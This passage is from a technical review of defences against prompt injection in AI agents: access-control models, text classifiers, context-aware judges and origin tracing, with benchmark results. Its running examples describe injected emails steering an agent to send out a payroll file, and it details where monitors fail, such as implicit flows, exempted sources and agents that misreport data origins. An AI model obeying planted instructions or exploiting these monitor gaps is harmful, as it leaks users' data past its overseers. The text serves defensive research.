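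The model was designed to prevent sabotage, so applying it to leaks stretches it somewhat. Its original rules wouldn't forbid emailing the salary file to a stranger, because that doesn't change any trusted record. The rule stops the leak only because Narisetty and colleagues count sending as a consequential action whose integrity needs protection. Miller and colleagues describe a separate rule for secrets, which lets a person or program with a given clearance write only to places classified at that level or higher. If C had clearance for payroll, this rule would stop it from emailing anyone outside the company, including the real auditor.

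The drop in level also creates practical problems. If C reads outside mail, it can't later send payroll records unless the user approves or the developer starts a fresh session without the email. A stricter variant of the model would forbid C to read the email at all. A looser variant would let C read anything without dropping a level, but it would rely on C to check what it reads, which the rule was meant to avoid.

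Some tasks require an agent to act on a stranger's text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding a meeting to a calendar if the email requests one. If adding a meeting counts as a high-integrity action, the agent must ask the user every time. People who are asked too often stop considering the questions carefully, and an attacker can write an email that persuades the user as well as the agent. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks developers can secure, and they consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

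### The comparison with SQL injection

David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases, to explain why developers can't protect a language model with the same remedy. Narisetty and colleagues use the comparison to argue that developers should stop relying on detection. In their account, developers defeated SQL injection by changing the structure of the system so that input couldn't act as a command, not by getting better at recognising malicious input.

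Suppose a website looks up customers by name, inserting whatever a visitor types between two single quotation marks in a database command. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by a new command, the database treats the mark as the end of the name and runs the new command. A filter could reject names that contain the mark, but it would also reject customers called O'Brien. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the command with a blank for the name, and the database treats anything typed there as a name, so it doesn't need to determine whether the visitor is an attacker.

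Narisetty and colleagues see the same pattern elsewhere, such as in buffer overflows, where an attacker's data spills into memory that controls what a program does. One remedy was to mark the memory that holds data so that the computer wouldn't run its contents as code.

The weak point, which they acknowledge, is that natural language has no equivalent of SQL's grammar, which lets a database determine exactly where a command ends and a value begins. Without that boundary, a developer cannot put an email in a prompt and be certain that the model will treat it only as data.

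Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model, and researchers have built agent systems such as CaMeL and Progent on this principle. This is reasonable because a tool call has a fixed structure, so ordinary software can reliably check whether a recipient is on a list.

But this gives an agent less protection than a parameterised query gives a database. The database fixes the command before it processes the visitor's text, whereas Agent C's model reads the stranger's email before it writes the call. Narisetty and colleagues concede that a monitor with access only to the tools' inputs and outputs can't trace how the model turned untrusted text into the details of a call. The history of SQL injection is a good reason to restrict what agents can do, but it doesn't show that restrictions will work as well for agents as they did for databases. Nor does it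 show that detectors are worthless. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools around checks on actions, accept detectors as one layer of defence.

### What permissions can't settle

Access control can establish that an action is permitted, but not that the user wanted it. Suppose C's user has told it to send the auditors whatever they need, and the policy allows C to send any payroll file to the auditors' address on record. The auditors ask for this month's file. A planted note in another email says that they also need the files for the last ten years. The policy would allow C to send them all, although the user may have wanted to send only this month's file.

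Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, where an injection can still make the agent misuse authority it was deliberately given. For instance, permission to run a project's tests is also permission to run whatever code those tests load. Evidence of manipulation is useful in such cases, because a system could ask the user to confirm a permitted action if the agent had read something suspicious.

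Rules based on trust also depend on correct labels for who wrote each piece of text. Anderson assumed that the computer had positively identified every user at all times, and left the means of doing so outside the reference monitor. An agent's system has to identify the author of each piece of text, which is harder. Systems usually treat the user's messages as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste in text that a stranger wrote. They also report that one deployed system treats unlabeled text as trusted, the opposite of the safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommend.

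Labels can also get lost between agents. If Agent B forwards the stranger's request to the payroll clerk, it has to include the stranger's label, or the clerk's agent will treat the request as a colleague's message.

Even careful labelling can miss some kinds of influence. Suppose the company has two approved addresses for its auditors, one of which belongs to a firm it no longer uses, and a stranger's email persuades C to choose the old firm's address. That address comes from a trusted record, so a system that tracks only where each piece of data came from would not flag the choice. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, because the untrusted text affected the choice without supplying the data.

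Finally, access control doesn't ensure that an agent's answers are true, and Agent A's summary of the payroll email is an example. Under the Biba model, the summary would have the same low integrity level as the email. The system could warn the user about that level, but it couldn't determine whether the summary was accurate. An employee who believed a false summary might send the payroll file themselves, and a monitor would have no agent call to block.

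## Laboratory tests of detectors that see only the text

When an email manipulates an agent into writing a false summary, a monitor has nothing to block. A text screen could stop the email before the agent writes the summary, but only if the screen recognises the email as manipulation. Researchers usually test this ability on collections of labelled texts, with no agent involved. In these tests, some detectors catch every planted instruction and others catch almost none. The same detector can catch nearly all of them in one collection and very few in another.

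### How a small injection classifier works

Most of these detectors are small language models that developers have retrained to classify texts as harmless or malicious. Developers start with an encoder, which converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and add a final layer that turns those numbers into a score from 0 to 1. They then train the model on labelled texts, adjusting it slightly with each batch so that malicious texts score higher and harmless ones lower. The detector flags texts that score above a threshold, usually 0.5 unless the developer changes it.

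A typical example is PIGuard, which Li and Liu (2024) introduced in *InjecGuard* and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published under its present name in *PIGuard*. They built it by training DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder from Microsoft, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, most of them from 20 public datasets. PIGuard took about 15 milliseconds to classify a text, while GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, took almost 8 seconds.

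Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* defines a text as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not it could do harm or is likely to work. In terms of the threshold formula, the classifier is designed to estimate p and ignore s and H. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. Under the new definition, the payroll email does not count as malicious, even if a thief wrote it, because it asks for a file but contains no attempt to override instructions.

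Both versions of Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* read at most 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. According to its documentation, developers should split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. If the system flags the whole text whenever one segment scores above the threshold, false alarms become more likely as the document gets longer, as they do over a long task.

### Measuring at a low false-positive rate

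Meta reports that the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. The test was private. It covered jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, so it didn't measure how well the classifier finds instructions planted in an agent's tool outputs.

Attacks are rare, as in Axelsson's example of network alarms, so it makes sense to fix the false-positive rate before comparing detectors. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) did this for injection detectors in *PromptShield*. They scored a large set of labelled texts, tried a range of thresholds, and chose the one that flagged about the desired share of harmless texts. A developer has to choose the threshold before real traffic arrives, but Jacob and colleagues chose theirs on the same texts they used for the final test. They later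 wrote that they should have used separate ones.

Under this procedure, the first Prompt Guard caught only 22.8% of the injections at its default threshold and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to about 1%, which reduced detection to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at the same false-positive rate in its own evaluation.

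Jacob and colleagues also trained their own detector from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, far larger than PIGuard. It caught 94.8% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. If 1 text in 1,000 is an attack, about 9% of its alarms would be correct at the looser setting and about 40% at the stricter one. At the stricter setting, however, it misses nearly a third of the attacks it catches at the looser one. These results probably overstate the detector's accuracy, since the test used many of the same kinds of attack as the training data, though with different wording. The test also left out tool use.

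Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text. AUC can favour the wrong detector because it covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag too much harmless text to be usable. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard had one of 0.765, but at a 1% false-positive rate InjecGuard caught 20.4% of injections and Prompt Guard only 12.8%.

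### Harmless text with suspicious words

Over-defence is the tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. Li and Liu give the example of someone asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAI v2, a popular open detector, classified the question as an injection, apparently because of the word "ignore". Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject from harmless sentences that each contain one to three such words. ProtectAI v2 correctly let through 56.6% of the sentences, and the first version of Prompt Guard let through less than 1%.

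To find the words that misled an early version of their own classifier, they then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

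This kind of repair may not carry over to other harmless texts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector from the same encoder as PIGuard. It made few mistakes on ordinary test texts but flagged 31% of the harmless texts about security, system prompts and similar subjects that the researchers had taken from public collections. Extra training on harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on texts the researchers had written themselves, but many remained on the public texts. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either. In one training run, 32% of all the difficult harmless texts scored 0.9 or more, so even a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged them.

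Shire and Kim chose these texts to be hard, so the 31% figure does not predict results for an ordinary inbox. The cause is easier to see with their simplest detector, a fixed list of suspicious phrases and patterns. It caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless texts, because people who discuss attacks use much of the same vocabulary as people who carry them out.

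A detector can also do well on over-defence by flagging very little. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general harmful-content detector, passed 99.7% of NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks in Li and Liu's tests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several newer safety models flag 0% to about 11% of NotInject's sentences, depending on the model and the number of trigger words. Those models are also general safety filters, so their low rates don't show that they would detect injections.

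Training the main model to resist attacks, instead of adding a separate detector, doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding a single trigger token to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%.

### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Most of these tests use prose, while agents often read records, lists and short confirmations. Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen detectors on this kind of text in an October 2026 study, which also supplied the error rates for an earlier example. The study used two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task.

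Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, all harmless because no attack was present. To produce injected outputs, Liu planted attack texts in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier exact search for the attack texts had failed because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats an output.

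The third test set came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. For each set, Liu chose the threshold at which a detector flagged 1% of harmless texts and measured how many injections it caught. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors and the two judges, which also received the user's request. The last column uses the default threshold and counts a harmless AgentDojo task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs.

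| Detector | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
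| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | Not reported |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | Not reported |

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injections in AgentDojo but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Some harmless outputs scored so high that raising the threshold enough to pass them reduced the share of attacks caught to 2.1%. One of these outputs, a confirmation that read "Password updated.", scored 1.00. The work on trigger words had not prepared PIGuard for text like this, which contains no instruction and no obvious trigger.

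The detectors ranked in a fairly similar order by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks. Liu measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.67 for false-positive rates but only 0.28 for detection rates, and the 0.28 could be due to chance with so few detectors. Between AgentDojo and BIPIA, the correlation for detection rates was 0.01. False-positive rates on prose did not predict those on tool outputs either. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs.

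A developer can therefore estimate a detector's false-positive rate by replaying an agent's own harmless tool outputs through it, but the sample has to be large. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, which is still compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7%. Checking whether the rate is below 0.1% would take several thousand harmless outputs.

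All the detection figures come from fixed attacks. Liu treats them as upper bounds because attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate, as Munirathinam (2026) notes in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. Liu also set the thresholds on the same harmless texts used to measure performance, which favours the detectors. In τ-bench, Liu planted the attacks in product names, and other detectors might have done better if the attacks had been placed elsewhere.

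### Why good scores don't carry over

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 emails, tables and programming answers from BIPIA. These included none of the attack texts in Liu's main BIPIA test, but the benchmark's creators had produced the training and test attacks in the same way and planted them in the same kinds of material. PIGuard's 95.1% therefore measures its performance on familiar material.

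The attacks on τ-bench were a more direct test. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted there, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. Having seen an instruction in training did not help PIGuard catch it inside a tool output. It caught 52.1% of the tool outputs that carried one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine.

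Horizon-Labs' detector performed best on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five public datasets they had used and found no attack texts from any of the benchmarks, although the search could detect only exact copies.

Two detectors don't fit the pattern. Sheltron's developers also trained their detector on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks with hardly any false alarms, although its documentation mentions no such training. The form of the training examples plausibly explains much of the variation, but this is not established for every detector because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough data for an audit.

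Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity. One classifier had an AUC of 0.996 when the test texts came from the same 18 datasets as the training texts, but its AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested it on each dataset after training it only on the others. Many of the datasets were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin showed that this was easy, since another classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

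Such shortcuts can lead developers to choose the wrong product. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared open detectors in November 2025. Liu notes that it used emails and tables from BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. A developer who relied on that conclusion and chose PIGuard for an agent like those in AgentDojo would have had to choose between frequent interruptions and almost no detection.

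### Adding the user's request

If text alone is often ambiguous, a detector that also has the user's request should do better. To test this, Liu gave two general-purpose models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the request and one tool output at a time. Liu asked each model whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and scored the output by the probability the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No".

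On both agent benchmarks, the judges caught a smaller share of injections (54% to 78%) than Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender. They were also much larger, so they cost more to run. Some estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the Llama judge on AgentDojo runs from about 27% to 75%, because a few harmless outputs with high scores made its threshold unstable.

Liu also gave the user's request to Sheltron, the only one of the fifteen detectors that could accept it. With the request, Sheltron flagged 26.0% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs at the default threshold, up from 10.6%, and 69.7% of τ-bench's, up from 4.4%. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 9.0% of AgentDojo's injections, down from 20.1%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it to interpret a request.

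Labelling the source of the text did reduce Sheltron's false alarms. When Liu marked the text as a tool result instead of leaving the source unspecified, the false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Sheltron's input format includes such labels, and additional information seems to help a small classifier when it has learned what that information means. However, the label also reduced detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% at a 1% false-positive rate.

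These results limit the case for adding context. A model given the user's task can still perform worse than a specialised detector without it, even though Chang and colleagues argued that some judgements require knowing the task. Someone who switched from Horizon-Labs to either judge would have caught fewer attacks on these benchmarks.

But Liu's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because it didn't test the same judges without the user's request. The judges had more information, while the best detectors had specialised training. Context was also of little use on the benchmarks. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit orders addressed to the model, which look suspicious whatever the user wants, and the harmless outputs that detectors flagged contained no instructions. The honest auditor's email is a harder case, because only the user's request and the company's records show that the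 agent should comply. The judges also didn't know the agent's permissions or its pending action.

Liu calls the judges "a diagnostic, not a defense" because they were meant to show what information the detectors lacked and which attacks it would reveal. Liu used only one prompt and did not test the judges against attackers who adapt. The prompt asked about unwanted actions and tasks, and the Qwen judge's results on BIPIA reflect that. It caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's own question. A broader prompt might have caught more of these, probably with more false alarms.

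### What screening the text is good for

A small classifier uses so little compute that it can run on everything an agent reads. The 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 takes about 19 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre chip. The classifier acts before the agent reads the text, so an email it correctly removes can't influence which of two approved addresses the agent chooses. A permission check may miss that influence because both addresses are approved.

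Screening only the text also doesn't require a list of each agent's permissions, so it works the same whether or not a company has an accurate one. A company may not know every tool its employees have connected to their agents, and a list that was right last month may be wrong today.

A detector that sees only the text can also catch manipulation that involves no action. Sheltron caught 87% of the BIPIA attacks that tried to change how a model answered its user, for example by altering the answer's form. These attacks are artificial, and a plausible lie in an email would be harder to spot. But even partial detection gives Agent A's user some protection against such manipulation, which a limit on tool calls cannot provide.

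Detection rates still vary by type of attack. BIPIA includes instructions to carry out an unrelated but harmless task. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other detector or judge caught at most 20%. Whether a miss matters depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only writes summaries might add an unrelated sentence, which is a nuisance, but one that can use an expensive cloud service could waste money on an unrelated task.

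### Whether a missed text would have done harm

Liu replayed tool calls without a language model, so there was no agent for the planted text to mislead. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector lets it through, though they note that the model might not obey it. These tests measure whether a detector recognises text labelled as an attack, but not s, the chance that the attack works, or H, the harm it would do.

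The gap can be large. In LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft competition, contestants wrote emails to manipulate an assistant. The organisers recorded how far each attempt got, including whether the assistant retrieved the email, called a tool, and sent the right content to the right place. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that only 0.814% of entries in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved everything the attacker wanted. These percentages don't measure the risk from an average email or the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, because the assistant had defences and contestants could try again after a failure.

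A detector could therefore miss many texts that would have failed anyway, or catch nearly every text but miss the one that works. Even a text that works may do little damage. If Horizon-Labs missed the same injection in an email to Agent A and in one to Agent C, the two misses would count equally in a laboratory test, even though only Agent C could send out the payroll file.

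## Laboratory tests of judges that also see the task, permissions or pending action

A detector that sees only the text can't treat Agent C's copy of the payroll email more seriously than Agent A's. Several research groups have built judges that also see information such as the agent's permissions, records of who authorised an action, or the call the agent is about to make. This extra information doesn't guarantee a better judge. Liu's judges saw the user's request as well as the text, but the best specialised text detectors still beat them on agent benchmarks.

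### Adding the agent's permissions

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of permissions. Its system scores an agent's proposed use of a skill, an add-on that lets the agent do something new, such as run code or send email. The score combines two numbers to estimate, from 0 to 1, how dangerous that particular use is.

One number is a prior that depends only on the skill. Permission to run code or use a database raises it the most, permission to read files about two-thirds as much, and permission to send email about a quarter as much. An unverified publisher also raises it. The prior is capped at 0.4, so permissions alone can't make a call look certain to do harm.

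The other number is specific to the call and starts from signs of danger in the user's request and the call's details. It then adds evidence from the run so far: whether earlier tool outputs came from untrustworthy sources, what the agent has already done, and whether outside text is flowing into a risky action such as sending a message. This evidence can raise the score substantially only if the skill fits the request.

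Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 450 calls from indirect prompt injection cases, a kind of attack they had kept out of the training data. Of these calls, 164 were dangerous, so the correct response was to block them. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average share of flagged calls that are dangerous as the flagging threshold falls. Ranking the calls at random would score 0.364, the share of all calls that are dangerous.

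| What the scorer uses | AUPRC | Dangerous calls among the 45 ranked riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 0.364 | About 16 |
| Permissions and publisher | 0.339 | About 4 |
| User's request and call details | 0.399 | 18 |
| The same, plus evidence from the run | 0.405 | 24 |
| All of these | 0.439 | 25 |

Permissions alone ranked the calls worse than a random order. A skill that can run commands may only be listing files, so its permissions are weak evidence that a given call is an attack. This fits the earlier argument that permissions belong in the estimate of harm, H, and not in p. Combining permissions with the other evidence gave the best ranking, but the gain may not be reliable. The paper's appendix gives scores of 0.443 without permissions and 0.449 with them for the same 450 calls, apparently under different settings.

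Zhang and colleagues refined their risk labels using some of the same information that the scorers receive, which could have favoured those scorers. However, the AUPRC didn't change when they used only the plain labels of allow, review or block. A bigger limitation is that no scorer in the table is a context-free screen. The one they call "text-only" reads the user's request and the details of the call, but not the stranger's text.

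A developer also has to set thresholds that turn the ranking into decisions. One set of thresholds caught only 15.7% of the malicious calls but blocked no harmless ones. Another set, applied to an equally good ranking, caught 51.9% of the malicious calls but blocked 33.8% of the harmless ones.

### The same action with and without authorisation

An agent can have permission to send email even if the user hasn't authorised a particular email. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice the difference. Each of their 50 scenarios keeps the operation fixed, including details such as the amount and recipient, and pairs it with four sets of authorisation records. Two sets permit the operation and two forbid it. For example, a $75 refund is permitted under an active authority to approve refunds of up to $100, but not after that authority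 is revoked.

A version for Agent C would keep the email to the auditors and the attached payroll file the same. The user's approval might be current in one set of records and withdrawn in another. A judge that always allowed or always blocked the email would be wrong half the time.

Three security specialists independently labelled the 200 cases and all agreed on 186. The main test used 160 cases. Whenever a judge allowed an operation, software carried it out in a local environment and checked the result. The eight judges differ in their prompts and settings as well as their underlying models.

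| Judge | Lawful operations allowed (of 80) | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | No usable answer (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 72 | 14 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 46 | 47 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 76 | 58 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 | 0 |

Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard, which checks for fixed categories of harmful content, as a control. It allowed nearly everything, which makes sense because a refund doesn't look harmful in itself. Two other judges made no mistakes, so these cases were too easy to distinguish between them.

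Qwen3.5-27B did make far fewer errors than Safeguard on a second set of 1,215 requests. These came from public examples of formal access policies, for which existing software can compute the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved 1 of the 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of the 767 lawful ones. Safeguard wrongly approved 12 and refused 174. In one case, it stopped a user from viewing an expense she had submitted, although the policy gave submitters that right.

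This set also contained 24 pairs with the same policy and question but different facts, which changed the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B got both answers right in 23 pairs, Safeguard in 20, and Qwen3.5-9B in only 4. Ordinary software can evaluate a formal policy exactly, so a language model is unnecessary for such requests. A model is more useful when the authorisation is in everyday language, as when C's user writes that the auditors may have whatever they need for this year's review.

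Jing and colleagues also found that a judge can appear safe because it is malfunctioning. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its decision. In 125 of the 160 cases, formatting errors made the answer unusable, and the system blocked the operation. No forbidden operation went ahead, but the judge had correctly refused only 22 of the 80 forbidden operations. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the answer into a valid format, 71 lawful operations went ahead and still no forbidden ones. A judge that hardly works can therefore have an attack success rate of zero, and readers may not notice the problem unless researchers also report how many lawful operations go ahead.

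With the forced format, the judge was right about all four sets of records in 34 of the 40 test scenarios, compared with 22 when the researchers asked only for a decision. The improvement was not reliable, though. In three repeat runs with some randomness, the same change of format led to 12 more lawful operations in one run, 27 more in another and 3 fewer in the last.

A second judge can do more harm than good. If Safeguard reviewed everything that Qwen3.5-27B approved in the set of formal policies, it would stop the one wrong approval but also block 171 lawful requests. For that mix of requests, the second judge is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Real traffic probably contains far fewer forbidden requests. If 1 in 1,000 were forbidden, the break-even ratio under the researchers' formula would be about 100,000, so even the 20,000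 units of harm from Agent C's leak wouldn't justify the second judge. This is a rough estimate because it depends on a single wrong approval.

### Comparing the pending call with the user's goal

Without authorisation records, a judge can still check whether a call makes sense for the task. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes such a check, which developers can add to their agents. A language model compares each proposed call with the user's goal before it runs, and each tool output with that goal afterwards. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent proposes to look up the weather and wire $1,000 to a stranger, the check stops the wire transfer. It would also flag the output if a weather tool returned the user's bank balance.

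OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained something unrelated to the user's goal. The default model, GPT-4.1-mini, detected 98.6% of that half at a 1% false-positive rate. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano detected none at that rate despite an AUC of 0.943, another example of how AUC can mislead. The default model typically took about 1.5 seconds per check, compared with milliseconds for a small text classifier.

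These cases seem easy. In the published example, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent looks up bank accounts. If Agent C's user had asked for a summary of the day's mail, emailing the payroll file would stand out too. But if the user had asked for help with the audit, sending the file would look related to that goal even if the address belonged to a thief. The check is designed to pass related actions that help with the user's goal, and none of the kinds of failure in OpenAI's test involves a reasonable action with the wrong recipient.

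*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traces the pending action back to the text that prompted it. A language model gives each earlier token an attention weight, which reflects how much that token influences the current one. AgentWatcher finds the short stretches of outside text with the highest average weight for the agent's action and keeps some of the text around them. The judge then reads these few passages instead of everything the agent has read.

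The judge is a second language model that receives these passages, the user's task, the pending action and a list of written rules. One rule defines an injection as text that takes control away from the original task. Another exempts harmless instructions that the agent needs to follow to complete the task. Developers can add their own rules, such as one that treats any instructions in Alice's email as harmless if the user asked the agent to read it.

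On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% for one style of attack and to zero for another. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. On a benchmark of web-browsing agents, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 31% to 2%. Safeguard, tested as an alternative, left attack success at 5% to 7% on AgentDojo and 4% on the web benchmark.

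Although the judge sees the action, its verdict is about the text. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent is about to look up a date, which is harmless, but the judge raises an alarm because a passage contains an instruction to send money first. Stopping the agent there could prevent a later payment, but it could also interrupt an agent that was going to ignore the instruction.

The rule about Alice's email has a different weakness, because it exempts everything from a source the user mentioned. If C's user asked C to read the auditor's email, a similar rule would exempt the request for payroll, even if it came from a thief passing as the auditor.

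### Tracing where a call's details came from

A judge can be more precise if it knows who supplied each detail of a call. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, record whether each one came from the user, from a trusted tool such as the contacts list, or from an untrusted tool such as the inbox. The system then applies up to three checks:

- **A classifier of patterns.** It compares the call with earlier honest and malicious runs, using facts such as which calls came before and how many details came from untrusted tools. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on. It doesn't interpret the wording of the outside text.
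- **A list of known values.** It holds recipients, account numbers and similar details from earlier honest runs. The system allows a doubtful call if these details are known and came from trusted sources.
- **A language model.** It judges the remaining calls using the user's request, the origin of each detail and short excerpts of the outside text.

Suppose Agent C reads the payroll email and proposes to send the payroll file to the stranger's address. The address came from the inbox, so the classifier would probably block the call or pass it on. If the classifier passed it on, the call would reach the language model, because the address wouldn't be on the list of known recipients. If C's user had asked only for a summary, the model would have a clear reason to block the call, because the user never asked C to email anyone.

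The decision would be harder if the user had told C to send the auditors whatever they need. The model is prompted to accept details from descriptive passages, such as the account number on a bill, and to reject details from passages that give the agent orders. It might therefore reject the address of an honest auditor who writes "please send the file to this address", yet accept a thief's address that appears in an ordinary-looking signature. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap with the example of a realistic fake invoice containing the attacker's account number. If C had taken the auditor's usual address from the company's contacts, the system could have used the list of known values to decide, without the language model.

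In a test on 5,380 recorded runs of seven simulated agents, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the honest runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. Used alone, the language model did about as well, allowing 98.0% of the honest runs and blocking 95.4% of the attacks, but it took about 2.4 seconds per run instead of less than a tenth of a second. The wording of its prompt mattered much more than the other two checks. With a plainer prompt that also advised it not to be too paranoid, the model allowed 82.0% of the honest runs and blocked 75.5% of the attacks.

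Agent-Sentry did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When tested without retraining on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark that includes shopping and software work, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of honest runs. In many of these tasks, the agent must pay a bill using whatever details are in a file, so a system that traces origins may not be able to distinguish an honest payment from an injected one. A version with hand-written patterns allowed 79.1% of honest runs and blocked 95.0% of attacks.

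The paper's abstract gives 95.1% and 94.3% for these benchmarks, but those figures come from patterns fitted to the same runs used for testing. When the fitting and testing runs were separate, the hand-written version allowed 87.1% of honest runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

Tracing origins makes the wording of an attack less important. Across three styles of injection, the block rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3%. But the agent itself records the origins, and a manipulated agent may report them wrongly. To catch some false reports, Agent-Sentry searches the outside text for the values in the call. Sequeira and colleagues say this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

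### Running the agent again with weaker outside influence

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks a call before it runs, without relying on the agent's account of its own reasons. The system gives the same model the same request and record of earlier actions, but with rewritten tool outputs. The rewriting turns computer-readable structures into plain sentences, and turns commands into reports of commands. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

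This rewriting should preserve the facts, so an agent that is following its user's request should usually propose the same tool call when run again. AttriGuard blocks the original call if the second run doesn't use the same tool. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, AttriGuard uses a language model to judge whether the original call still fits the request.

The researchers used AgentDojo to test four fixed styles of attack. Average attack success fell from 16.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero with Llama 3.3 70B. Without attacks, Gemini completed 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.6%, while Llama completed 54.4%, down from 59.8%. Runs took about three times as long.

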